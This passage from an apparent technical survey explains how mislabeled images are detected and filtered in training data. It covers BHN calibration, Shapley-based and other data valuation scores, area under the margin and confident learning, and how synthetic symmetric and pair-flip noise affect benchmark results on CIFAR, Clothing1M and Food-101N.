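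A small sample of checked images gives only a rough estimate of recall, so a threshold set from it would be imprecise. If 500 checked images include 45 wrong labels and the filter catches 36 of them, its recall is 80%, give or take 6 points. BHN avoids this problem because its calibration set needs only right labels, which are usually plentiful, but it controls only the false discovery rate and leaves recall unknown.

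### Why not just train on the clean labels?

Anyone with 20,000 clean labels could train a classifier on them and ignore the noisy data. BHN's scorer is such a classifier, trained on only half of the clean images. Yu and colleagues tested BHN with scorers of different quality, and the best ResNet-18 scorers had a test accuracy of 87.06% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on CIFAR-100. The table compares these scorers with the ResNet-18 models trained on the filtered data.

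| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best scorer, clean images only | 87.1% | 55.8% |
| After filtering, 60% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 49.6% |
| After filtering, 40% instance-dependent noise | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| After filtering, 30% asymmetric noise | 90.1% | 62.5% |

At 60% noise, the filter's output is worse than the network that did the filtering, assuming the main experiments used a scorer about as good as the best one. That seems likely on CIFAR-100. At this noise rate, a scorer with 49% accuracy gave an F1 of about 0.83, and F1 rose with the scorer's accuracy. The main run's F1 was 0.88, so its scorer's accuracy was probably well above 49%.

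The amount of data left after filtering explains these results. On CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, about 11,900 images remain, 5% of them with wrong labels, so the final model has few more images to learn from than the scorer's 10,000 clean ones. On CIFAR-100, about 14,900 remain, but 23% of their labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 at 30% asymmetric noise, about 21,000 remain, only 3% of them with wrong labels, which is enough for the final model to beat the scorer by 3 points.

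A fairer baseline would train on all 20,000 clean images. Yu and colleagues did not run this test, but training on 21,000 nearly clean images gave 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 20,000 clean ones would probably give about 90%. That would beat filtering at 40% and 60% noise and roughly match it at 30%. The CIFAR experiments therefore show that BHN finds wrong labels, but not that filtering is a better use of the clean labels than training on them.

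Results on Clothing1M are similar. Lee and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights reaches 75.2% accuracy when trained on only the roughly 50,000 clean images. CleanNet reaches 74.7% and BHN 75.5%, though each also used a million noisy images.

Trusted images can be used for both filtering and training. Deep k-NN, for instance, adds them back before the final training, though BHN does not. Lee and colleagues trained a network on the noisy images with CleanNet, then trained it further on the clean ones. Its accuracy rose to 79.9%, almost 5 points higher than with the clean images alone. The noisy images therefore help, but it is less clear that they need filtering. An earlier method kept every noisy image and adjusted the loss for known confusions between classes. Its accuracy was only 69.8% after training on the noisy data, but reached 80.4% after further training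 on the clean images. However, it had more information to work with, because it used the correct classes of some noisy images, while CleanNet used only whether their labels were right.

The objection is also weaker when clean labels are scarce. BHN needs far fewer than its 10,000 calibration images at the noise rates in its experiments, and a few hundred should be enough at rates of 10% or more. It used the other 10,000 images to train the scorer, and an off-the-shelf network might make those unnecessary. CLIP classifies CIFAR-10 with 90% accuracy without any training labels, better than BHN's best scorer. A filter that used CLIP's scores would need only the few hundred clean labels for calibration, far too few to train a good classifier from scratch. Yu and colleagues did not try this, and it would probably fail on Clothing1M, where CLIP's accuracy is only about 40%.

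A "no" from a checker is also of little use for direct training, because it marks the label as wrong without giving the right one. A class with no checks has no images known to be clean to train on. CleanNet can use the "no" answers and can filter the unchecked classes. With no checks for 70 of the 101 dishes in Food-101N, it still raised the classifier's accuracy by 1.75 points.

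## Can each training example be scored by its effect on validation accuracy?

A clean validation set can also show whether a training example helps. If leaving one example out of training makes the model more accurate on the validation images, that example may be mislabeled. Data valuation methods score every training example by its effect on validation accuracy.

The simplest score is the leave-one-out value, which is the model's validation accuracy with the example minus its accuracy without it. Computing it for $N$ examples takes $N$ extra training runs, and the result is often uninformative. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a cat, both labeled "dog", removing either one changes accuracy little because the model still trains on the other, so both look harmless. The effect of one image is also hard to measure, since with 100 validation images, for example,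 accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's gains among its members. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies it to training data. The method adds training images one at a time in a random order and retrains the model after each addition. An image's Shapley value is the average change in validation accuracy when it is added, over all possible orders. The two mislabeled photographs now share the drop in accuracy, since each is added before the other in half of the orders.

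Let $D$ be the training set and $U(S)$ the validation accuracy of a model trained on a subset $S$. The value of image $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of a given size, so every size counts equally. The values of all images add up to the accuracy gained by training on the whole set. An image that never changes the accuracy gets zero, and two images that always have the same effect get the same value.

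Computing the scores exactly requires training a model on every subset of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add images one at a time in random orders, retraining the model each time, and stop each order once accuracy is close to that of the full model. This is still far too slow for a deep network. If one training run took ten minutes, a single complete order of CIFAR-10 would take almost a year. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019) found that sampling could handle about a thousand examples with simple models such as logistic regression.

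### KNN-Shapley

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) showed that Shapley values are easy to compute for a nearest-neighbor classifier. KNN-Shapley replaces the network with such a classifier, usually applied to features from a pretrained network. It checks training labels against trusted validation images, whereas the neighbor votes described earlier check noisy labels against each other.

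Let the training images be numbered by their distance from one validation image, with image 1 the closest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if training image $i$ has the same label as the validation image and 0 if not. $U(S)$ is now the number of matching labels among the $K$ closest images in $S$, divided by $K$.

The derivation compares adding image $i$ with adding image $i+1$ to a subset $S$ that contains neither. The choice can affect $U$ only if fewer than $K$ images in $S$ are closer to the validation image than these two, because otherwise neither would be among its $K$ nearest neighbors. In that case, the difference in $U$ is $(m_i - m_{i+1})/K$.

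There are $i-1$ closer images in the training set. With the Shapley weights, the number of them in $S$ is equally likely to be $0, 1, \dots, i-1$, so it is below $K$ with probability $\min(K,i)/i$. This gives the recursion

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The calculation starts with the farthest image, whose value is $\phi_N = m_N/N$ if there are at least $K$ training images. That image contributes only when fewer than $K$ others are present, which happens with probability $K/N$, and it then adds $m_N/K$.

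Suppose the validation image is a cat, $K$ is 1, and there are three training images of cats. The closest has the label "cat", the second "dog" and the third "cat". The recursion gives

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac16,\qquad \phi_1 = -\tfrac16 + 1 = \tfrac56.$$

Going through all six orders confirms this. Each entry is the change in accuracy when the image joins.

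| Order of joining | Image 1 (right) | Image 2 (wrong) | Image 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The values sum to 1, which is the accuracy with all three images. The mislabeled image lowers accuracy in only one order, when it displaces image 3 before image 1 is added. The leave-one-out values would be 1, 0 and 0, which do not distinguish the mislabeled image from image 3, whose label is correct.

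With many validation images, a training example's final value is the average of its values over all of them. Most of the computation goes into calculating distances and sorting the training set once per validation image. Each sort takes time proportional to $N \log N$ for $N$ training examples. A later variant, *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), needs only linear time.

KNN-Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbor classifier, but they can differ greatly from those of the network it replaces. Jia, Wu and colleagues compared them with close estimates of a small network's Shapley values on 1,000 MNIST digits, some of them altered to fool a classifier, and found a rank correlation of only 0.08. KNN-Shapley is better understood as a separate score for suspicious labels than as a fast approximation of the network's Shapley values.

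### Influence functions and TracIn

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They use the validation loss, which changes smoothly, in place of accuracy. Removing example $i$ changes that loss by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means that removal should lower the validation loss, so the example is suspect.

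A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $H$ would have more than 100 trillion entries. Approximations avoid building the matrix, but the computation they need still grows with the number of examples times the number of weights. The formula is also accurate only for very small changes in how much an example counts in the training loss, and deleting the example is a larger change.

Instead of the matrix, TracIn uses several copies of the network saved during training. It computes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the validation loss gradient at each copy, then adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate. A negative total means that training on the example tended to raise the validation loss. The self-influence version of TracIn discussed earlier replaces the validation gradient with the example's own gradient, so it needs no validation set.

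### LAVA

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares the training set with the validation set directly, so its values do not depend on the classifier trained later. It uses a method called optimal transport. If each training image is a small pile of sand and each validation image is a hole, optimal transport finds the way to fill the holes that takes the least total work, where moving sand farther takes more work. That total is the distance between the two sets.

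The cost of moving sand from a training image $x$ with label $y$ to a validation image $x'$ with label $y'$ has two parts:

$$d(x, x') + c\,W(y, y').$$

The first term is the distance between the two images' features. The second term, weighted by the constant $c$, is the distance between their classes, measured as the transport distance between the training images labeled $y$ and the validation images labeled $y'$.

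Suppose both parts are 1 for a matching pair and 5 for a cat and a dog, and $c$ is 1. The total for moving a correctly labeled cat to a validation cat is then 2. For a cat labeled "dog", the total is 6 whether it moves to a validation cat (1 + 5) or a validation dog (5 + 1).

LAVA scores each image by how fast the total distance would grow if the image had more weight and the others had less. The transport solver produces these rates as a by-product, so no retraining is necessary. An exact solution is too slow for large datasets, so LAVA uses a standard approximation whose running time grows almost linearly with dataset size.

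Just and colleagues also prove that the transport distance helps bound a model's validation loss. But the bound contains an extra term, which is small only if training and validation labels usually agree on similar images. Wrong labels break this condition, so the bound is weakest for the datasets that most need filtering.

The next table lists what each score requires in addition to the noisy training set and the clean validation set.

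| Score | Other inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Training procedure | One training run per example |
| Sampled Shapley | Training procedure | Up to one run per example in each random order |
| KNN-Shapley | Features | One sort of the training set per validation image |
| Influence functions | Trained network | Gradients and an approximate matrix inverse |
| TracIn | Saved copies of the network | Gradients for every example and copy |
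| LAVA | Features | One large transport problem |

### How well do the scores find flipped labels?

Ghorbani and Zou checked training examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, and found the mislabeled ones early on all three datasets they tested. On two of the three, checking in order of leave-one-out score did about as well as checking at random.

Jia, Wu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and took features from a MobileNet trained on ImageNet. KNN-Shapley found the wrong labels sooner than sampled Shapley values or leave-one-out. It did about equally well with features from five ImageNet networks. It also did best on a set of flower photographs with 10% wrong labels.

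Harder images gave much worse results. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023), Wang and Jia tested KNN-Shapley with 10% flipped labels and two cutoffs. One flags the lowest 10% of values, which requires knowing the noise rate. The other splits the values into two clusters and flags those below the lower cluster's center. The table shows F1 scores.

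| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Flagging a random 10% would give an F1 of 0.10, so KNN-Shapley was barely better than chance on cats and dogs. It used features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With the same kind of features, SimiFeat reached an F1 of 0.75 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, at a noise rate of about 16%. Cats and dogs are an unusually hard pair, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the features are not the only problem. Wang and Jia also corrected a flaw in how KNN-Shapley treats subsets with fewer than $K$ images, but the correction didn't change any of the scores in the table.

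Just and colleagues tested LAVA on CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to 25% of the training images. In their main test, which used 10,000 clean validation images, LAVA found wrong labels faster than influence functions, TracIn and KNN-Shapley. They had also trained the feature network on those validation images. With 2,000 validation images, LAVA found 80% of the wrong labels after removing half of the training set, while random removal would have found 50%. The best competing score needed 10,000 validation images to match this.

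That is a weak result for a filter, because only about 10,000 of the 25,000 deleted images had wrong labels, a precision of 40%. Fang and colleagues' filter, which uses no clean labels, had more than twice that precision and a higher recall on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise. Much of the difference may come from the features, because Fang and colleagues' network started from pretrained weights, while LAVA's network learned from only 2,000 images.

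*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark, compares eleven scores under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 training examples, 100 validation examples and noise rates from 5 to 20%. For CIFAR-10, the features come from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The benchmark splits each method's scores into two clusters and flags the examples in the lower-scoring one.

The best detector was Data-OOB, which doesn't use the validation set. It trains 1,000 simple classifiers on random resamples of the training set. An example's score is the share of classifiers not trained on it that predict its given label. This is close to Brodley and Friedl's voting filter. On MiniBooNE, a table of particle-physics measurements, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65 with 20% label noise, compared with 0.53 for KNN-Shapley and 0.29 for random scores. Jiang and colleagues report the same general pattern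 on CIFAR-10.

KNN-Shapley and sampled Shapley values found wrong labels clearly better than chance, but LAVA and leave-one-out did not. Jiang and colleagues suspect that LAVA did poorly because its default transport cost is more sensitive to damaged features than to wrong labels. The small validation set may also have hurt LAVA, since 100 images leave about ten per CIFAR-10 class for estimating the distances between classes. The benchmark's "influence function" was near chance too, but it compares models trained on random subsets with and without an example, so its result is little evidence about how well the gradient formula works.

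Later work ranks the older scores the same way. *LossVal* (2024) reports that Data-OOB and KNN-Shapley do well at finding wrong labels and LAVA at finding noisy features, and that its own new score beats both Data-OOB and KNN-Shapley on wrong labels. *For-Value* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, tests a case that requires trusted images. It flips half of the labels in a set of cat and dog images and scores those images using 200 others. When half the labels in a two-class problem are randomly wrong, they carry no information about the classes, so a vote among neighbors with noisy labels cannot work.

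### Why a low value need not mean a wrong label

A low value means that an example does not help, and a wrong label is only one possible reason. When Ghorbani and Zou added white noise to correctly labeled photographs of dogs and fish, the photographs' values fell as the noise increased. They also measured the value of data from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, and the center in Nottingham got a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients who later developed the disease were not noticeably older than the others. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that the center's unusual patients, rather than bad records, explain its negative value.

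The KNN-Shapley recursion shows how rarity and redundancy affect the score. If image $i$ has the wrong label and the next image has the right one, the wrong label lowers the value by

$$\frac{1}{\max(K, i)}$$

relative to that next image. With $K = 5$, this is 0.2 for the five images closest to a validation image but only 0.01 for the hundredth. A mislabeled hairless cat that is far from every validation image therefore gets a value near zero. So does a correctly labeled cat among thousands of similar ones, because they all share the credit. If all $N$ labels match that of the validation image, each one is worth just $1/N$.

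Finding wrong labels can even conflict with finding useful examples. In OpenDataVal, Data-OOB was the best at detecting wrong labels but often worse than chance at identifying the most helpful examples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) compares two ways to score a nearest-neighbor classifier: soft-label scoring counts the share of neighbors with the right label, while hard-label scoring counts only whether the final prediction is right. Removing examples identified by hard-label values raised accuracy significantly, but those examples were not necessarily the mislabeled ones. Soft-label values are better for finding label errors, while hard-label values are better for improving the classifier.

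*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) shows that the same data can get different values depending on whether performance is measured by accuracy, F1 or log-loss.

Filtering by these scores still requires a cutoff. Many Shapley values lie close to zero, and their signs can depend on a few validation images, which is a problem for using zero as the cutoff, even though it seems natural because a negative value means that the example lowers validation accuracy on average. On MNIST, using Wang and Jia's cluster rule to choose the cutoff lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.53, although the values stayed the same. Calibrated p-values like BHN's could set the cutoff, but computing them would require valuing a second set of clean images as if they were training data.

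An unbalanced validation set can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose a correctly labeled image of a dog resembles a cat and is the tenth-closest training image to several validation images. With $K = 5$, its label can lower its value by 0.1 for each of those validation images that shows a cat and raise it by 0.1 for each that shows a dog. These effects roughly cancel if cats and dogs are equally common among them, but if there are nine cats for every dog, the dog image gets a negative value and a filter may delete it.

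Wrong validation labels do similar damage, because they lower the scores of the correctly labeled training images closest to them. Just and colleagues argue that 10,000 validation labels are easy to obtain, since crowd workers charge about $12 per thousand. But in CIFAR-10N, even a majority vote of three crowd workers was wrong for 9% of images, so a clean enough validation set would need more careful checking and cost more.

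## How are filters tested, and what does random noise make easy?

Most tests of a filter add artificial noise to a clean benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the usual test has six steps:

1. Treat the original labels of the 50,000 training images as correct.
2. Choose a type of noise and a noise rate, change that share of the labels, and keep a record of the changes.
3. Run the filter on the noisy labels without giving it the record.
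4. Compare its flags with the record to get precision, recall and F1.
5. Delete the flagged images and train a new network on the rest.
6. Measure the new network's accuracy on the 10,000 test images, whose labels nobody has changed.

Researchers can compare the accuracy after filtering with that of two other networks, one trained on the full noisy dataset and one, often called the oracle, trained only on the images whose labels the experimenter left alone. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test on CIFAR-10 with 60% random errors in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. Accuracy was 36.7% with the full noisy dataset, 82.1% after filtering and 89.2% for the oracle. Their filter therefore recovered about 86% of the accuracy lost to the noise.

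Step 1 is only approximately true. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 5.85% of CIFAR-100's test labels are wrong. If its training labels are wrong at the same rate, a perfect filter tested with 10% artificial noise would also flag the original errors, which make up about 5% of the dataset. These flags would count as mistakes, so the filter's measured precision could not exceed about 65%. Such errors may explain why Pleiss and colleagues beat the oracle on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise (65.5% accuracy compared with 64.5%). They suspect that their filter also removed mislabeled or ambiguous images from the original dataset.

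### One noise rate, two meanings

With ten classes, 60% symmetric noise makes 60% of labels wrong if the random replacement label can't be the true class, but 54% if it can. Yu and colleagues exclude the true class, so in their experiments 40% of cats keep the label "cat" and 6.7% get each of the nine other labels. If the true class were included, 46% of cats would be labeled "cat" and 6% would get each of the other labels.

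Whether random relabeling can pick the true class matters most at extreme noise rates. With ten classes and 90% noise, if the true class is excluded, a cat is equally likely to have any of the ten labels, so the labels carry no information. If the true class can be picked, 19% of cats are labeled "cat" and 9% get each other label, which is enough for a method to learn something. With 100 classes the choice hardly matters, since at 60% noise at least 59.4% of labels are wrong either way.

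Papers do not always make clear whether a random label can be the true class. Pleiss and colleagues write that mislabeled images get labels "uniformly at random", which could mean either. Their results suggest that they excluded the true class. At 80% noise, their network trained on all the images had an accuracy of 16.6%. Networks that memorize their labels tend to have an accuracy near the share of training labels that are correct, which would be 20% if the true class was excluded and 28% if it was not.

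### Why random errors are easy to outvote

Symmetric noise is easier to outvote than pair-flip noise because it spreads the wrong labels across many classes. For example, suppose the features are perfect, so all ten neighbors of a cat image are cats, and each neighbor's label is wrong independently of the others.

At 60% symmetric noise, the chance that the vote is right depends on how many neighbors have the true label. If four do, the vote is right 99% of the time, because four of the other six would have to share the same wrong label just to tie. If three do, it is right 83% of the time, and if two do, 20% of the time, assuming ties are broken at random. Weighting each case by its probability gives 82% overall.

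At 40% pair-flip noise, at least six of the ten neighbors are labeled "cat" 63% of the time, and the vote is tied five to five 20% of the time. If half of the ties count as correct, the vote is correct only 73% of the time.

Pair-flip noise harms the filter even more than these percentages suggest. Under symmetric noise, the filter misses a cat mislabeled "dog" only if the vote comes out as "dog", which is one of nine possible wrong outcomes. Under pair-flip noise, "dog" is the only possible wrong outcome, so the filter misses the mislabeled cat whenever the vote is wrong.

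| | 60% symmetric | 40% pair-flip |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor has the true label | 40% | 60% |
| Neighbor has the most common wrong label | 6.7% | 40% |
| Ten-neighbor vote is right | 82% | 73% |
| Recall of the filter | 98% | 73% |
| Precision of the filter | 89% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Using more neighbors makes the vote more accurate in both cases if the features stay perfect. With 50 neighbors, the vote is right more than 99% of the time under symmetric noise and 92% of the time under pair-flip noise.

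Measured results show a similar gap. When Yu and colleagues ran the voting version of SimiFeat on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, its precision was 88% and its recall was 91%. With 30% pair-flip noise, precision fell to 64% and recall to 84%. With perfect features, the calculation above would give 80% and 90% for pair-flip noise, so imperfect features probably account for part of the drop.

Symmetric noise also produces obviously wrong labels, whereas human annotators mostly confuse similar classes. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five similar classes, such as five kinds of tree. A random wrong label comes from a different group 96% of the time, so a network that could only recognize the groups would have enough information to spot most of the errors.

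Pair-flip noise is often just as unrealistic in this respect. Yu and colleagues give each mislabeled image the next class on the list, and CIFAR-10's list is alphabetical, so cats are labeled as deer and dogs as frogs. This tests how a filter handles concentrated errors, but it is a poor test of how the filter handles errors between classes that look alike.

### Why rare errors are harder to flag precisely

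As an earlier example showed, a filter's precision falls when wrong labels are rare, so tests at high noise rates make it look good. Suppose a filter flags 95% of the wrong labels and 8% of the right ones in a set of 50,000 images.

| | 10% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 4,750 of 5,000 | 28,500 of 30,000 |
| Right labels flagged | 3,600 of 45,000 | 1,600 of 20,000 |
| Precision | 57% | 95% |
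| F1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Yu and colleagues measured an even larger drop. The F1 of SimiFeat's vote fell from 0.88 to 0.51 as they lowered symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 from 60% to 10%. Their figures for 60% noise imply that it flagged 90% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. A filter that flagged the same shares at 10% noise would have an F1 of 0.49, so having fewer wrong labels in the data is enough to explain the whole drop.

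At 10% noise, most of the false flags must come from the features. If an image's ten neighbors all shared its true class, and each had only a 10% chance of a wrong label, the vote would almost never be wrong. But SimiFeat's F1 of 0.51 implies that it flagged roughly 15 to 20% of the correct labels, unless its recall was unusually low, so many images probably had neighbors from other classes.

Pleiss and colleagues also found that all the filters they compared had the most trouble at low noise rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Tests at 60% noise are therefore a poor guide to how filters perform on datasets like CIFAR-10N, where a majority vote of crowd workers leaves 9% of the labels wrong.

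Reporting precision at a fixed recall can show this. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a detector's precision when its threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the wrong labels. For the filter in the table, this would be 57% at 10% noise and 95% at 60% noise.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is the baseline in many comparisons of filters. It estimates how many labels in each class are wrong, so it doesn't need to know the noise rate. Pickler and colleagues describe the procedure, which amounts to the following:

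1. Split the training set into parts, and for each part train a network on all the others. Every image then gets class probabilities from a network that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all images with that label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign each image to the class whose threshold its probability exceeds. If it exceeds several, choose the most probable of those classes. If it exceeds none, leave the image out of the count.
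4. For each given label, count how many images were assigned to each class, and scale the counts up to cover all images with that label.
5. Use the counts to decide which images to flag.

The thresholds allow for networks that assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. Suppose the average, used as the threshold, is 0.7 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. A photograph labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.65 and a dog probability of 0.30 exceeds only the cat threshold, so it counts as a cat mislabeled "dog".

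Suppose 5,000 images have the label "dog". The procedure assigns 3,200 of them to dog, 800 to cat and 1,000 to no class. The 800 assigned to cat seem to be mislabeled. They are 20% of the 4,000 assigned images, so the procedure estimates that 20% of all 5,000 labels, or 1,000, are wrong. One version of confident learning flags the 800 images assigned to cat. Another, called prune by class, flags the 1,000 images with the lowest dog probability. A third, called prune by noise rate, flags the 1,000 images whose cat probability exceeds their dog probability by the most.

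### The area under the margin

The area under the margin, introduced by Pleiss and colleagues, uses the whole course of training instead of several networks. At each epoch, an image's margin is the score of its given class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class. The area under the margin, or AUM, is the average over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{k\neq y} z_k^{(t)}\Big).$$

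A cat image mislabeled "dog" might have margins of −4, −3, −1 and 2 in four successive epochs. By the last epoch the network has memorized the label, so the margin looks like that of a correctly labeled image. The average is still −1.5, because for most of training the other cat images led the network to favor "cat".

To find a cutoff without trusted labels, Pleiss and colleagues add a fake class to the training data. On CIFAR-10, they give one image in eleven this eleventh label. These threshold samples share nothing that sets them apart from the other images, so the network can fit their labels only by memorizing them, as it does with wrong labels. The filter flags any remaining image whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs. Training stops before the first cut in the learning rate, when the network has memorized little. A second run with different threshold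 samples checks the images that had the fake label in the first.

This works very well for random errors and fails badly for heavy pair-flip noise. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | Trained on everything | After filtering | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 75.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| 40% symmetric | 56.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 20% pair-flip | 76.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| 40% pair-flip | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |

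Pleiss and colleagues attribute the failure to the cutoff. When 40% of cats are labeled "deer", the network gives a typical cat image a deer probability of about 40%, so a mislabeled cat has a margin that is only slightly negative. Only one image in eleven has the fake label, and the network gives that class a probability of about 9%. The threshold samples therefore have much lower margins than the mislabeled images, and the filter misses most wrong labels.

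They argue that such systematic errors are probably uncommon in practice. But recall was already poor at 30% pair-flip noise, and the crowd workers who labeled CIFAR-10N sometimes swapped trucks and automobiles almost that often.

Jia, Li and colleagues replace the average with a small network that takes the probability of an image's given label at each epoch and predicts whether the label is wrong. Training it required known errors, so they corrupted CIFAR-100 labels themselves. They also tested it on errors confined to CIFAR-100's groups of similar classes, and it beat the AUM at every noise rate.

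The same detector, trained only on artificial errors, also worked on real ones. On WebVision50, which has about 100,000 web images in 50 classes, deleting the labels it flagged raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.4%. On a 100,000-image subset of Clothing1M, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.2%. Filtering with the AUM gave 80.2% on WebVision50 and 66.5% on the Clothing1M subset. Artificial noise can be useful for building a detector, even if tests on it overestimate how well the detector will do on real errors.

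### A benchmark of detectors

Pickler and colleagues ran many detectors under the same conditions. They describe a detector by three choices: whether the network that evaluates an image was also trained on it, how to measure the disagreement between the network's output and the label (for example, by the loss or the margin), and how to combine the measurements from different epochs. Confident learning only partly fits this scheme because it also uses statistics of the whole dataset.

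| Detector | Network trained on the image | Disagreement | Epochs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Yes | Loss | Last |
| Dataset cartography | Yes | Loss | Averages the probabilities, then computes the loss |
| AUM | Yes | Margin | Averages the margins |
| Averaged probabilities | Yes | Margin | Averages the probabilities, then computes the margin |
| Confident learning | No | Class thresholds | One |

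Mixing and matching these choices gave eight new detectors, including the fourth one in the table.

The metric is again the share of wrong labels that a detector misses when it flags as many images as there are wrong labels. If 10,000 labels are wrong and a detector misses 700 of them, it also wrongly flags 700 correct labels, so precision and recall are both 93%. A detector that flagged at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels at 20% noise and 50% at 50% noise.

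The next table shows the percentage missed under artificial noise. The confident-learning row is the prune-by-class version.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pair-flip | CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 9.0 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 49.3 |
| Dataset cartography | 7.6 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 41.4 |
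| AUM | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 22.2 |
| Averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Confident learning | 9.3 | 9.3 | 33.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 63.1 |

Tests with symmetric noise hide large differences between detectors. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, all five detectors miss between 9% and 14% of the errors. With pair-flip noise at the same rate, the best detector misses 18% and the worst misses 63%.

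The margin does better than the loss under pair-flip noise because it compares the given label with the most probable other class. Suppose a network gives one image a probability of 0.40 for its given label and about 0.07 for each of the other nine classes. It gives a second image 0.40 for its given label, 0.55 for one other class and almost zero for the rest. The loss is 0.92 for both images, but the margin is positive for the first, whose label is probably right, and negative for the second, which looks like a typical pair-flip error.

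Confident learning does poorly under pair-flip noise partly because it scores each image with a network that did not train on it. When Pickler and colleagues computed the AUM this way, it missed 18.7% of the pair-flip errors on CIFAR-10 instead of 8.3%. They suggest this is because each network learns from fewer images and because scores from different networks may not be comparable. Using separate networks did help some detectors on tabular datasets where the network had memorized many wrong labels.

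The averaged-probability detector also beat confident learning when both flagged the number of images that confident learning had chosen. That test might seem fairer than fixing the number, since confident learning normally chooses it. In it, on CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, confident learning missed 13.6% of the errors and the averaged-probability detector missed 1.5%.

Real errors are harder to find than symmetric noise. Again, the table gives the percentage missed.

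| Detector | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, "worst" | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise rate | 9.0 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 18.5 |
| Final loss | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Dataset cartography | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| AUM | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Averaged probabilities | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning | 37.4 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |

Food-101N and CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise have nearly the same noise rate and number of classes. The best detector in the tables misses 33% of the errors on Food-101N and 9% on CIFAR-100. The images also differ in many ways, so the type of noise may not explain the whole gap. In one class of Clothing1M, 1,185 of the 1,334 checked labels were wrong, and most detectors did no better than random flagging.

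The averaged-probability detector is the safest choice among those tested, because it was near the top in all 17 combinations of dataset and noise, seven of them on tabular data. But the benchmark doesn't show whether it is better than SimiFeat or a CLIP-based filter, because Pickler and colleagues left out detectors that use pretrained features. They wanted every detector to work from the noisy dataset alone. Their metric also assumes that a specialist corrects every flagged label. A false flag then only takes up some of the specialist's time, whereas a filter that deletes images would lose a useful example.

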